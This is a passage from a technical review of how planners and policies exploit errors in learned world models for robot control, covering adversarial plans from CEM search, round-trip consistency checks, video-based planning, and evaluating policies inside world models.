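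Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. In this example it makes the planner too optimistic but causes no regret, because no better push was available. It causes regret when an overrated push beats a better one. Suppose the real distances are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, and the model's errors have standard deviation σ. On average, the real share of the winner's apparent advantage is

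τ² / (τ² + σ²),

and the rest is error. The table keeps σ at 1 centimetre and the average real distance at 12.

| Standard deviation of real distances | Real share of the advantage | Predicted distance of the chosen push | Its real distance | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0% | 9.1 cm | 12.0 cm | 12.0 cm |
| 1 cm | 50% | 7.9 cm | 10.0 cm | 9.1 cm |
| 3 cm | 90% | 2.9 cm | 3.8 cm | 3.4 cm |

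Large real differences between candidates protect the planner from the model's errors, but these differences may shrink during the search. Each round of the cross-entropy method (CEM) samples around the best candidates from the previous round, so the candidates become more alike. If their real differences shrink faster than the model's errors, the errors increasingly determine which candidate the planner chooses.

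Errors are rarely independent across candidates. An error that all candidates share, such as every predicted distance being 2 centimetres too short, does not change their ranking. In the example with equal pushes, a correlation of 0.9 between any two errors would reduce the winner's average overrating from 2.9 standard deviations to 0.9.

Errors that only similar pushes share are more dangerous for CEM, which returns the average of its best candidates. If the model overrates every push that catches the handle, it also overrates their average, and CEM samples more pushes like them in the next round. If the errors were independent, the averaged push would be as likely to be underrated as overrated.

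Two models with almost the same average error can lead to very different planning results. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) added random noise to the predictions of a perfect model of a small grid, where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the noise affected only details irrelevant to the task, but 37 per cent of the time when it mainly affected the agent, key and door, even though the two models' total errors were within 1 per cent of each other. At each step the planner compared 256 action sequences using one noisy prediction of each, so it had many chances to pick a sequence that the noise made look better than it was.

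Ranking the candidates well overall may not be enough for good planning. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) also measures how much the predicted and real top 10 per cent overlap, because CEM acts only on the candidates with the lowest predicted cost.

### An imagined game without fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber described a well-known early case in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. These movements had no such effect in the real game.

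In the least random version of the imagined game, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps, close to the maximum of 2,100. In the real game it survived for 193, while an agent that moved at random survived for 210. To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, so that the agent couldn't rely on any one error. At the best setting, it survived for 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one. Increasing the randomness further reduced survival in the real game to 753 steps.

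### Running the plan after every round

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a planner's search produces an adversarial plan with current latent world models. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when carried out. They compare such plans to adversarial examples in image recognition, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks optimized until a classifier confidently labels it a cat.

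In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues planned with DINO-WM and a standard CEM search, using 30 rounds of 300 candidates and keeping the best 30 each time. After every round, they took the plan the search would have returned and ran it in the simulator from the starting position. Most benchmarks report only the final success rate with replanning, which doesn't show what happens during a single search.

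Across 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30. The predicted cost fell throughout. In a search of 60 rounds, success fell to 28 per cent. The decline was smaller with LeWM, another latent model, on two other tasks. Success fell from 68 to 64 per cent on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80 to 77 per cent on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

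Tian and colleagues also ran 50 candidates from the same round on Wall and compared their predicted and real costs. On average, 85 per cent of a predicted difference between two candidates was real at round 10, but only 44 per cent was at round 20. The selection effect would produce such a drop as the candidates become more alike.

The adversarial rate, used to compare planners, is the share of problems solved by the plan from at least one round that the final plan fails to solve. The table covers CEM and a related search, MPPI, which averages all the sampled sequences and gives more weight to those with a lower predicted cost.

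| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
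| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the first seven planners need repair and the other six are sound. The boundary between 14 and 8 per cent is not sharp because each planner lost so few problems, but tests on separate problems put ten of the combinations in the same groups. The rates near zero show that a long search doesn't always lead to failure. But even with no failures in 50 problems, the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

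The adversarial rate may overstate how many good plans the search loses. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems in at least one round, but never more than 56 per cent (about 83) in any single round. Some early plans may have reached the goal by luck, and the rate includes those as losses too. The fall in the success rate from 56 to 39 per cent is a more cautious estimate of the loss.

All 13 combinations use latent models in simulation, so the results don't show how often a search ends in an adversarial plan when the model generates video or when a real robot carries out the plan.

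### Clipped actions and normal-looking predictions

An obvious remedy is to keep every sampled action within the range of the training data, as Ebert and colleagues' planner did in 2018. On Wall, this raised the final success rate from 39 to 52 per cent and lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 per cent. On TwoRoom, it lowered the adversarial rate from 7 to 1 per cent but reduced success from 77 to 70 per cent. On Cube, the adversarial rate stayed at 16 per cent and success fell from 64 to 61 per cent. Only 3 per cent of the actions on Cube had been out of range, so most of the bad plans there were sequences of in-range actions whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

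Another remedy is to reject plans whose predicted future looks unfamiliar. Tian and colleagues tested whether novelty scores could separate plans that still worked from plans that had become adversarial. The distance from the predicted final state to its nearest training example had an AUROC of 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, no better than chance. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63, respectively. The predicted cost did little better than chance.

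Novelty scores fail here because the planner searches for a future that looks like the goal. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans ended in a predicted frame as close to the training data as a real frame would be. A score based on the size of the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, at 0.61, but no better than chance on Cube.

One runtime signal did help. Tian and colleagues trained four more versions of the Wall predictor and had the planner penalize plans on which the five versions disagreed. Success rose from 39 to 61 per cent, but the method required training and running the extra predictors.

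### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, compares a plan's actions with its predicted states. An inverse dynamics model infers the movement between consecutive predicted states. If the planned movement is much larger than the inferred movement or points in another direction, the actions don't match the predicted states.

The models in this study predict only one state for every five actions. Comparing the states before and after those actions can reveal the total movement, but not the individual movements, because an agent that moves 1 centimetre and then 3 can end up in the same place as one that moves 3 and then 1. On TwoRoom, one network's estimates of each action were no better than always guessing the average, while another network's estimates of the sum were almost perfect.

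For a plan with H blocks of five actions, the mismatch is

r(a) = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖²,

where ẑ_t and ẑ_{t+1} are consecutive predicted latents, g is the sum that the network infers from them, and s(a_t) is the sum of the planned actions in block t. The planner adds this mismatch to the predicted cost ĉ:

c̃(a) = ĉ(a) + β · [σ(ĉ) / σ(r)] · r(a)

Here σ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round. Dividing by σ(r) and multiplying by σ(ĉ) puts both terms on the same scale, and β sets how much the mismatch counts.

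The check only has to make a bad plan score worse than a good one, not identify every bad plan. This happens when the bad plan's weighted mismatch exceeds the good plan's by more than the score advantage the model wrongly gives the bad plan.

With the check, CEM's final success rate rose from 39 to 76 per cent on Wall, from 64 to 79 on Cube and from 77 to 81 on TwoRoom. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56 to 94 per cent. The check added at most 3.1 per cent to the planning time in the cases measured, and the world models needed no retraining. Stopping the search early gave success rates of at most 56 per cent on Wall and 68 on Cube, even with the best stopping point chosen in hindsight.

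The check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, and the gain was statistically significant for five of them. It produced no significant gain for the six with low rates, and some of them did worse. With JEPA-WM on PushT, for example, success fell from 67 to 52 per cent. Measuring the adversarial rate first can therefore help engineers decide whether to add the check.

The check does not make an unlimited search safe either. When the search on Wall ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76 to 65 per cent. The check could also miss a plan in which the gripper moves exactly as commanded but the model is wrong about how the mug responds, because the gripper's movement alone may reveal the planned action.

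### The error behind the Wall result

Tian and colleagues traced the bad plans on Wall to a fault in the released training data. In the recorded camera frames, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but its stored position changes by only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

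The model's validation loss looked normal, presumably because the validation data had the same fault. When the researchers corrected the positions using the simulator and trained the model further, success rose from 39 to 82 per cent and the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 per cent. Further training on the uncorrected positions gave a success rate of only 42 per cent in a smaller test.

The most dramatic result in the study therefore depends partly on a mistake in one dataset. The mistake can't explain the 47 per cent adversarial rate on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, or the rates of 16 and 17 per cent on Cube. Among the planners with high adversarial rates, the round-trip check also helped least on Reacher, raising success from 37 to 41 per cent. Reacher's actions are forces on the joints, and their sum is a less reliable guide to where the arm will end up.

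### Planning by gradient

CEM needs only a score for each candidate action sequence. A gradient-based planner calculates how a small change in each action would affect the predicted cost, adjusts the whole sequence to lower that cost, and repeats. Each adjustment takes one rollout, while a round of CEM takes hundreds. But the gradient can lead the planner directly to sequences whose cost the model wrongly predicts to be low.

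In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between a plan's real and predicted distance from the goal. In 50 problems on PointMaze, in which a ball has to reach a target in a maze, this difference grew as the gradient-based planner worked, but was almost zero with CEM. They suggest that CEM is more robust to model error, but Tian and colleagues' results on Wall and Reacher show that it is not robust in general. PointMaze is one of the two combinations in which Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost no problems.

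Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining DINO-WM. In the first, the planner proposes actions, the simulator computes their actual outcomes, and the model trains on the resulting trajectories. This should correct the model's errors in the situations that the planner's search reaches.

The second method changes the recorded examples instead. It finds the small changes to a latent z and an action a that would most increase the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next latent z′ anyway:

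min_θ E[ max_δ ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ]

Here f_θ is the dynamics model, and δ_z and δ_a are the changes, which have a fixed maximum size. This method doesn't need a simulator.

The table gives success rates in 50 problems per task, with replanning.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on the planner's trajectories | After training on perturbed examples | CEM, original model |
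|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

Training on the planner's own trajectories helped only on PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how irregularly the predicted cost changes with the actions, rather than missing data. They say the gradient-based planner gets stuck on actions whose cost is low only in the model. Their plots for PushT show that training on perturbed examples smoothed the predicted cost, while training on the planner's trajectories hardly changed it. However, they trained on those trajectories for only one pass, which weakens the result as evidence against planner-generated data in general.

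Perturbed examples can also teach the model something false. If a latent is changed enough to move the mug noticeably, the recorded next state is no longer correct. In tests on Wall, large changes to the latent lowered success, though large changes to the action did not.

With the retrained model, the gradient-based planner matched or beat CEM on these four tasks in about a tenth of the time. Each problem counts for 2 percentage points, so the lead on PointMaze is three problems. Agrawal and colleagues also used the Wall recordings released with DINO-WM, so the label fault may have affected their Wall scores.

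Gradient-based planners can also use a second test of success. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example in which CEM found a plan for PushT with a lower predicted cost than the expert's, 4.40 against 4.75, by using actions up to 2.3 times as large. The paper's gradient-based planner also decodes the predicted latents into measurements such as positions and compares these with the goal, so a plan has to match the goal in both forms. With LeWM, its average success rate on four tasks was 94.8 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for CEM. But it also started from actions proposed by a network trained on expert recordings, so the second test may not account for the whole gain.

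### Search over generated video

Video models give a planner other errors to exploit. In *Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a vision-language model suggests instructions, a video model generates several clips for each, and the planner extends the clip that seems closest to completing the task. Du and colleagues warn that this search can favour clips in which an object jumps to its destination, or in which the last frame hides the part of the scene that is still wrong. They discard any clip that raises the score by more than a fixed amount, but don't report how often this happens.

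A larger search still improved their generated plans. When the task was to line up blocks, the share of videos showing it completed rose from 4 to 56 per cent as the planner tried more instructions and clips. People judged these videos by eye, so the result doesn't show whether the additional successes would work on a robot. Kim and colleagues argue that whether a larger search helps also depends on support.

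If a video model hardly responds to the action, its predictions give the planner little basis for choosing between plans. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a test in which DreamDojo generated videos for twelve candidate plans. The videos looked plausible but didn't follow the commands, so their scores barely differed, and the system succeeded in 17 per cent of test cases.

Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, tested a check similar to the round trip on models that generate a video and the robot's actions together. An inverse dynamics model infers the actions from the video, and a selector compares them with the proposed ones. The selector also scores whether the actions are smooth and within limits, and how far the task progresses in the video. Choosing among four candidates this way raised success from 6 to 24 per cent on RoboLab and from 75.1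 to 78.3 per cent on LIBERO, both sets of simulated robot tasks.

The RoboLab result comes from only 50 attempts, and the inverse-dynamics check alone reached 16 per cent. With four equally good candidates, the winner is overrated by only about one standard deviation on average, so the experiment is weak evidence about a search through thousands. Measuring an adversarial rate for video models would require running the plan after each stage of a growing search, which neither this study nor the one by Du and colleagues did.

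Training a policy inside a video model is also a search, because it reinforces whatever actions the model shows succeeding. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) checks each imagined success by replaying the same actions with fresh random noise, and penalizes the attempt if the second video shows a failure. Suppose 300 action sequences would all fail in reality, but each has a 20 per cent chance of appearing to succeed in any one video. About 60 would appear to succeed the first time, and about 12 would do so twice. But the replay won't expose a failing action that the model always shows succeeding.

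In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) update the video model as the policy changes. They first trained the model on 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy and improved the policy inside it. Then they recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and trained the model further on those. On LIBERO, the policy's average success rate rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent, while an earlier method, WMPO, reached 50.9 per cent with the same number of recordings. On three tasks with a real Franka robot arm, success rose from 51 to 80 per cent.

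This result supports the use of planner-generated data more than the results of Agrawal and colleagues do, but the update was only one of several changes. Jiang and colleagues also used a different video model and started many rollouts close to the critical moments of a task, which leaves less time for errors to build up. The comparison with WMPO doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

### What replanning repairs

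A planner that observes the real scene and searches again can recover from many overrated plans. In Tian and colleagues' tests, replanning raised CEM's success rate from 64 to 70 per cent on Cube and from 77 to 85 per cent on TwoRoom.

On Wall, success was 88 per cent with replanning and 39 per cent without it, but replanning explains only part of the difference. The standard procedure with replanning also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans start to get worse. The first of these shorter searches solved 54 per cent of the problems, and the second plan brought the total to 88 per cent.

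Replanning does not change the model. If the gripper misses the mug because the model wrongly predicts a firm contact, the scene hardly changes, and the next search may well choose the same action again. Improving each search therefore still helps. The round-trip check raised success with replanning from 70 to 81 per cent on Cube, but only from 88 to 89 per cent on Wall. On Wall, it also raised the share of problems solved by the first plan alone from 54 to 66 per cent.

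That difference matters most when the first mistake can't be undone, as when a mug falls off the table. For such tasks, the success rate of the first plan is more informative than the success rate after several attempts.

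## How the same fault affects different uses of a prediction

When a planner uses predictions to rank actions and then replans, a new camera frame soon corrects some of the model's errors. Developers also use predictions as videos for the robot to follow, as training data for a policy, and as simulated environments for testing one. In these uses, real frames often arrive late or not at all. A video that wrongly shows a mug sticking to the gripper could lead a planner to choose one bad push, train a bad habit into a policy, or give a bad policy a good test score.

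Researchers have rarely measured these effects. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots and world models. Only four of them turn predictions into actions, carry the actions out and score the result.

### Ranking candidate actions

An error that doesn't change the order of the candidate actions does no harm to a planner that only ranks them. The same error can cause harm when the planner compares a prediction with something the model didn't predict, such as a camera measurement. Suppose the camera shows a mug 5 centimetres from its target. The best push would leave it 6 centimetres away, but the model predicts 4. The planner therefore chooses to push the mug rather than leave it alone, and the mug ends up farther from the target.

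One of the four benchmarks measures how much today's models help with ranking. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, connected a range of image and video models to the same planning loop. A policy proposes a few action sequences, the world model predicts what the agent would see after each, and the planner scores the predictions and carries out the best sequence, or just its start. They used four simulated tasks:

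- In active recognition, the agent has to name an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an extreme angle. It can move up to ten times to get a better view.
- In image-goal navigation, it has to come within half a metre of the place where a photograph was taken.
- In question answering, it explores a home and then answers a question about it.
- In manipulation, a robot arm pushes buttons, slides a block, fits a part onto a peg or stacks cups.

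The table compares a vision-language model acting alone with the same model using predictions. Question answering is scored from 0 to 100, and the other figures are success rates.

| Task | No world model | Best model as released | Best model after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active recognition | 50.3% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Image-goal navigation | 35.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Question answering | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
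| Manipulation | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

Predictions helped most when the agent only had to look around or move through a building. In manipulation, the gain was 2 percentage points, or four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changes of viewpoint are easier to predict than contact. But when a different, diffusion-based policy proposed the arm's movements, predictions raised its success rate from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent. Some of that gain may come from having five proposals to choose from, because the policy alone carries out its own choice.

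In active recognition, the agent uses predicted views both to choose its next movement and as evidence about what the object is. It stops once it is more than 95 per cent confident of its answer. If the model generates a convincing door handle that isn't there, the agent could stop with a wrong answer before taking another real look. This error does harm even if the model ranks the movements correctly.

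Good-looking predictions did not reliably lead to success. Zhang and colleagues rated visual quality with two networks trained to match people's preferences. They measured controllability as 1 − LPIPS, comparing the predicted view with the real view after the same action. Success in active recognition rose with controllability, which they conclude matters more than visual quality. However, any visible error in the prediction lowers this measure, even if the model followed the action correctly. Moreover, the most successful model in active recognition was Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes text prompts instead of precise movements.

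Further training on recordings that pair actions with views helped most models. As the number of training examples rose from 400 to 80,000, success in active recognition rose from 56.8 to 61.0 per cent with Stable Video Diffusion and from 60.3 to 63.3 per cent with Wan 2.1. With this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Stable Video Diffusion did better than the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 did without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding such data helps more than using a better video generator. The smaller version of Wan 2.2 is a counterexample, since the training raised its success in active recognition by only 0.9 points and did not change its success in navigation.

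Raising the average number of predictions per episode from 3 to 11 also raised success with Stable Video Diffusion from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent. A long search can still produce adversarial plans, but this planner compared only two to five candidates at a time. With five equally good candidates, the highest-scoring one is overrated by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, less than half as much as with 300.

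### Following a generated video

When a planner ranks actions, each prediction comes from a known action, but a robot that follows a generated video has to infer its actions from the frames. UniPi, a 2023 system, generated a video of a task from a text instruction and used an inverse dynamics model to turn the frames into movements.

The inverse dynamics model returns a movement for any pair of frames, even if no movement could lead from one to the other. Suppose a gripper can move at most 3 centimetres between frames, but in the video it jumps 12. The model might return the largest movement it has learned, which leaves the real gripper 9 centimetres behind the one in the video. If the model also infers the later movements from pairs of generated frames, the gripper starts each of them from the wrong place, however realistic the rest of the video is. A planner that ranks several rollouts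 might never choose one with such a jump, but a robot given only one video has no alternative.

*Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* describes a method, GVP-WM, that treats the video as a suggestion. The video model Wan 2.1 receives the first image and the goal image and generates the frames between them. The encoder of DINO-WM then turns those frames into latents v_t. The planner looks for a sequence of states z and actions a that minimizes

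λ_v Σ ‖z_t/‖z_t‖ − v_t/‖v_t‖‖² + λ_g ‖z_T − z_g‖² + λ_r Σ ‖a_t‖²,

subject to z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t).

The first term keeps the plan close to the video. It compares only the directions of the latents, because generated frames can produce latents of unusual magnitude. The second term brings the plan's last state z_T close to the goal z_g, and the third discourages large actions. The weights λ set the importance of each term. The constraint requires every state to follow from the one before under the world model f, which also takes a few earlier states and actions as input.

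The search starts from the video's latents and may violate the world model's dynamics. The penalty for violations grows in each round, so the plan follows the video at first and the dynamics later. A jump from one side of the scene to the other has to become a series of movements that are possible under the world model. The planner replans after every action.

The table gives success rates on Push-T and Wall, with 50 problems in each setting. The "adapted" videos come from Wan 2.1 after further training on 100 demonstrations, and the "expert" videos are recordings from the simulator.

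| Method | Push-T, 25 steps | Push-T, 50 steps | Push-T, 80 steps | Wall, 25 steps | Wall, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, no video | 74% | 28% | 6% | 92% | 74% |
| UniPi, video from the released model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| UniPi, adapted video | 10% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 18% |
| UniPi, expert video | 52% | 18% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| GVP-WM, video from the released model | 56% | 12% | 4% | 86% | 76% |
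| GVP-WM, adapted video | 80% | 30% | 6% | 94% | 90% |
| GVP-WM, expert video | 98% | 72% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

UniPi failed in about half of the shortest Push-T problems even when the video was a faultless recording, so turning frames into actions must itself cause errors. On Wall, where the agent touches nothing, the same procedure always worked with expert videos. Contact probably makes small errors in the inferred movements more harmful, because they change how the block turns.

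GVP-WM also tolerated blur better than UniPi. Averaging every three consecutive frames of the expert videos lowered UniPi's success on the shortest Push-T task from 52 to 16 per cent, but reduced GVP-WM's only from 98 to 96 per cent. With ten frames averaged, GVP-WM still succeeded 82 per cent of the time, while UniPi almost always failed. This blur resembles the averaged futures that some models predict, although here the frames came from one real sequence, not several possible ones.

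Planning with a bad video can be worse than planning with none. In a separate comparison on the shortest Push-T task, GVP-WM solved 68 per cent of problems when planning without a video. Videos from the released model lowered this to 56 per cent, a difference of six problems, while adapted videos raised it to 82 per cent. That gain depends on letting the plan depart from the video. When the planner had to keep the video's latents and could choose only the actions, success with adapted videos fell to 12 per cent.

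Replanning from new camera frames prevented only some of the failures, raising success from 44 to 56 per cent with videos from the released model. The system generates its video once, at the start, so a new frame corrects the agent's position but not the errors in the video.

In the published examples, GVP-WM failed when the agent in the video passed through the T-shaped block and when it jumped straight to the goal. When the video showed the agent in two places at once, the method recovered in one example and failed in another. The constraint only makes the plan agree with the world model, so it does not guarantee that the plan will work. The Wall results come from a released version of DINO-WM, so they may share the data fault that Tian and colleagues found.

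*From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to use video prediction to control a robot. A network can decode actions directly from its internal video features, which leaves an engineer nothing to inspect before the robot moves. It can learn compact codes that stand for actions, but these may mix the robot's own effects with other changes in the scene. Or it can produce a visible target, such as a video or a path, for a controller to follow. An engineer can check the target, but reading it and turning it into movement adds errors.

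### Training on imagined data

When developers train a policy inside a world model, the policy learns from the model's false predictions. If the model shows a weak grip lifting a mug, training makes weak grips more likely in similar scenes. The finished policy receives real frames on the robot, but it has already learned the wrong response to them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, tried to reduce the influence of such lessons. A policy chooses eight movements at a time, a video model generates the next eight frames, and a reward model judges from those frames whether the task is done. A further network estimates how unreliable the frames are, as a number H between 0 and 1. The reward R then becomes

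R̂ = (1 − αH) · R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. To train the network that estimates H, Chen and colleagues had the video model replay recorded actions, then compared its frames with the recorded ones. The target combines four scores, for visual features, depth, motion and image quality.

The policy learns by comparing attempts within a group. The training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more likely the attempt's actions become. Suppose one of eight attempts is a real success with H = 0.1, another is a false success with H = 0.8, and the other six fail with a reward of zero.

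| Strength of the penalty | Advantage of the real success | Advantage of the false success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| α = 0.3 | 1.86 | 1.34 |
| α = 1 | 2.41 | 0.20 |

With the weaker penalty, the policy still learns a good deal from the false success. If the false success is the only success in the group, the penalty has no effect, because it shrinks the reward, the group average and the standard deviation in proportion, and the advantage stays at 2.47. The formula also doesn't correct the opposite error, where an action that would really work fails in the video, because a reward of zero stays zero whatever H is.

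On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate was 48.7 per cent before this training, 60.9 after training without the penalty and 63.7 with it. The penalty raised success from 69.2 to 77.2 per cent on tasks that vary the position of objects and from 49.6 to 52.2 on tasks that vary the objects themselves, but lowered it from 64.0 to 61.6 on tasks that vary the goal. With α = 1 instead of 0.3, success on the goal tasks rose to 66.2. The paper is inconsistent about whether α was the same for all three groups, and choosing it after seeing the scores would exaggerate the method's benefit.

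On a real humanoid robot, the policy trained with the penalty succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for the policy trained without it and 27 for the original. The difference of three successes between the first two is weak evidence that the penalty helped.

The estimate of H did well in a small test. People labelled 18 of 50 generated clips as hallucinated, and the network separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality scored 0.31, which is below chance, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the others. Developers who filter imagined training data by sharpness might therefore keep the wrong clips.

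Invented objects are another possible source of false lessons. In WFM-Eval, Khose and colleagues tracked objects in generated and recorded robot videos and counted those that appeared or disappeared only in the generated version. On recordings of one humanoid robot, NVIDIA's Cosmos Predict2 produced about 11 such events per 100 frames, and its successor, Predict2.5, produced 21. After the researchers trained both models to predict actions on the LIBERO benchmark, Predict2 succeeded in 95.5 per cent of attempts and Predict2.5 in 86.7. The gap was widest on the longest tasks, where Predict2 succeeded in 89.6 per cent of attempts and Predict2.5 in 69.4.

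Khose and colleagues take this as a sign that models that invent objects mislead policies. The evidence is thin, because they compared only two models, which differ in other ways. They trained both on recorded LIBERO demonstrations, so the test doesn't show what happens when a policy learns from clips with invented objects. Their overall hallucination score also ranked the models differently on another dataset, AgiBot, where Predict2 fell from first of five to last, slightly behind Predict2.5. A developer who tested only on AgiBot would have had no reason to expect Predict2 to win on LIBERO.

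Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, tested training on generated clips more directly. They used six world models to generate 25 clips each for two tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell. They added actions to the clips with an inverse dynamics model, then trained a policy called π0.5 on them. They also used the world models as planners, with the inverse dynamics model turning each predicted future into movements. Each figure for the trained policies comes from 100 attempts.

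| World model | Policy trained on its clips: bottle | Policy trained on its clips: bell | Model as planner: bottle | Model as planner: bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 7% | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |
| RoboMaster | 7% | 68% | 8% | 20% |
| Vidar | 13% | 53% | 2% | 19% |
| WoW | 45% | 71% | 20% | 21% |
| Wan 2.2 | 15% | 41% | 12% | 20% |

The policy trained on real recordings succeeded 77 per cent of the time with the bottle and 66 per cent with the bell. RoboMaster's clips were as good as real ones for teaching the bell task but nearly useless for the bottle. When RoboMaster was used as a planner, the robot pressed the bell in only 20 per cent of attempts. This may be because a robot following a single prediction is exposed to every error in it, while a policy trained on many clips can average out errors, except those that appear in every clip.

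Video quality was also a better guide to some uses than to others. Shang and colleagues combined 16 measures of video quality into one score, which had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings, 0.60 with success after training on the clips and 0.36 with success in planning. The last two comparisons included so few models that the difference between 0.60 and 0.36 could be due to chance.

### Testing a policy inside the model

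To compare five policies, a developer can run them in a world model instead of on a robot. Each policy chooses an action based on a generated frame, the model generates the next frames, and the process repeats. Only the first frame is real, so nothing corrects an error until the developer compares the results with real trials.

Shang and colleagues trained five versions of π0.5 on between 10 and 100 per cent of the available data to vary their ability. They ran each version inside a world model, had a vision-language model judge success, and compared the success rates with those in the RoboTwin simulator using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when one set of rates plotted against the other forms a rising straight line. Success rates in CtrlWorld agreed well with those in the simulator, and those in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 agreed less well. *BWM* (2026) lists the correlations for this benchmark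 as 0.986 for CtrlWorld, 0.978 for its own model and 0.483 for Cosmos-Predict 2.5.

Five policies are too few to distinguish most of these models. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.80 to 0.999 for CtrlWorld and from −0.70 to 0.96 for Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Ranking a policy trained on a tenth of the data against one trained on all of it is also easier than ranking two good policies that differ slightly.

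A high correlation doesn't mean that the success rates are right. In both models, the policies succeeded more often than in the simulator, which Shang and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting to successful recordings. This is the optimism bias that MiraBench measures. If p is a policy's real success rate, s the share of its real successes that the model shows as successes, and b the optimism bias, the success rate in the model is

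p̂ = s · p + b · (1 − p) = b + (s − b) · p.

With s = 0.95 and b = 0.6, a policy that succeeds 20 per cent of the time appears to succeed 67 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time appears to succeed 88 per cent of the time. The model ranks the policies correctly, and apparent success correlates perfectly with real success, but a developer who needs at least 60 per cent success would accept both policies. The model also shrinks the difference between them from 60 percentage points to 21, so detecting it takes more rollouts.

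Even the ranking of policies can be wrong if they fail in different ways. Suppose policy A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and otherwise misses the mug, which the model usually shows correctly (b = 0.1). Policy B succeeds 50 per cent of the time and otherwise lets the mug slip, which the model nearly always shows as a success (b = 0.9). With s = 0.95 for both, A appears to succeed 69.5 per cent of the time and B 92.5 per cent. For this reason, *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares policies' types of failure as well as their success rates. It also reruns the same policies in the original simulator to measure how much the results vary by chance.

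Comparisons with real robots also show that a model can rank policies accurately while overestimating their performance. *RoboWorld* reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world ranking of eight policies, and the correlation grew with the number of trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in the model than on the robot, but argues that this doesn't matter when comparing policies that differ substantially. The starting scenes resembled the model's training data, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar scenes. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested a model trained to keep long rollouts stable. This model matched the real ranking better than an earlier one, but both made the tasks look easier than they were. The comparison used only five real attempts per policy on each task.

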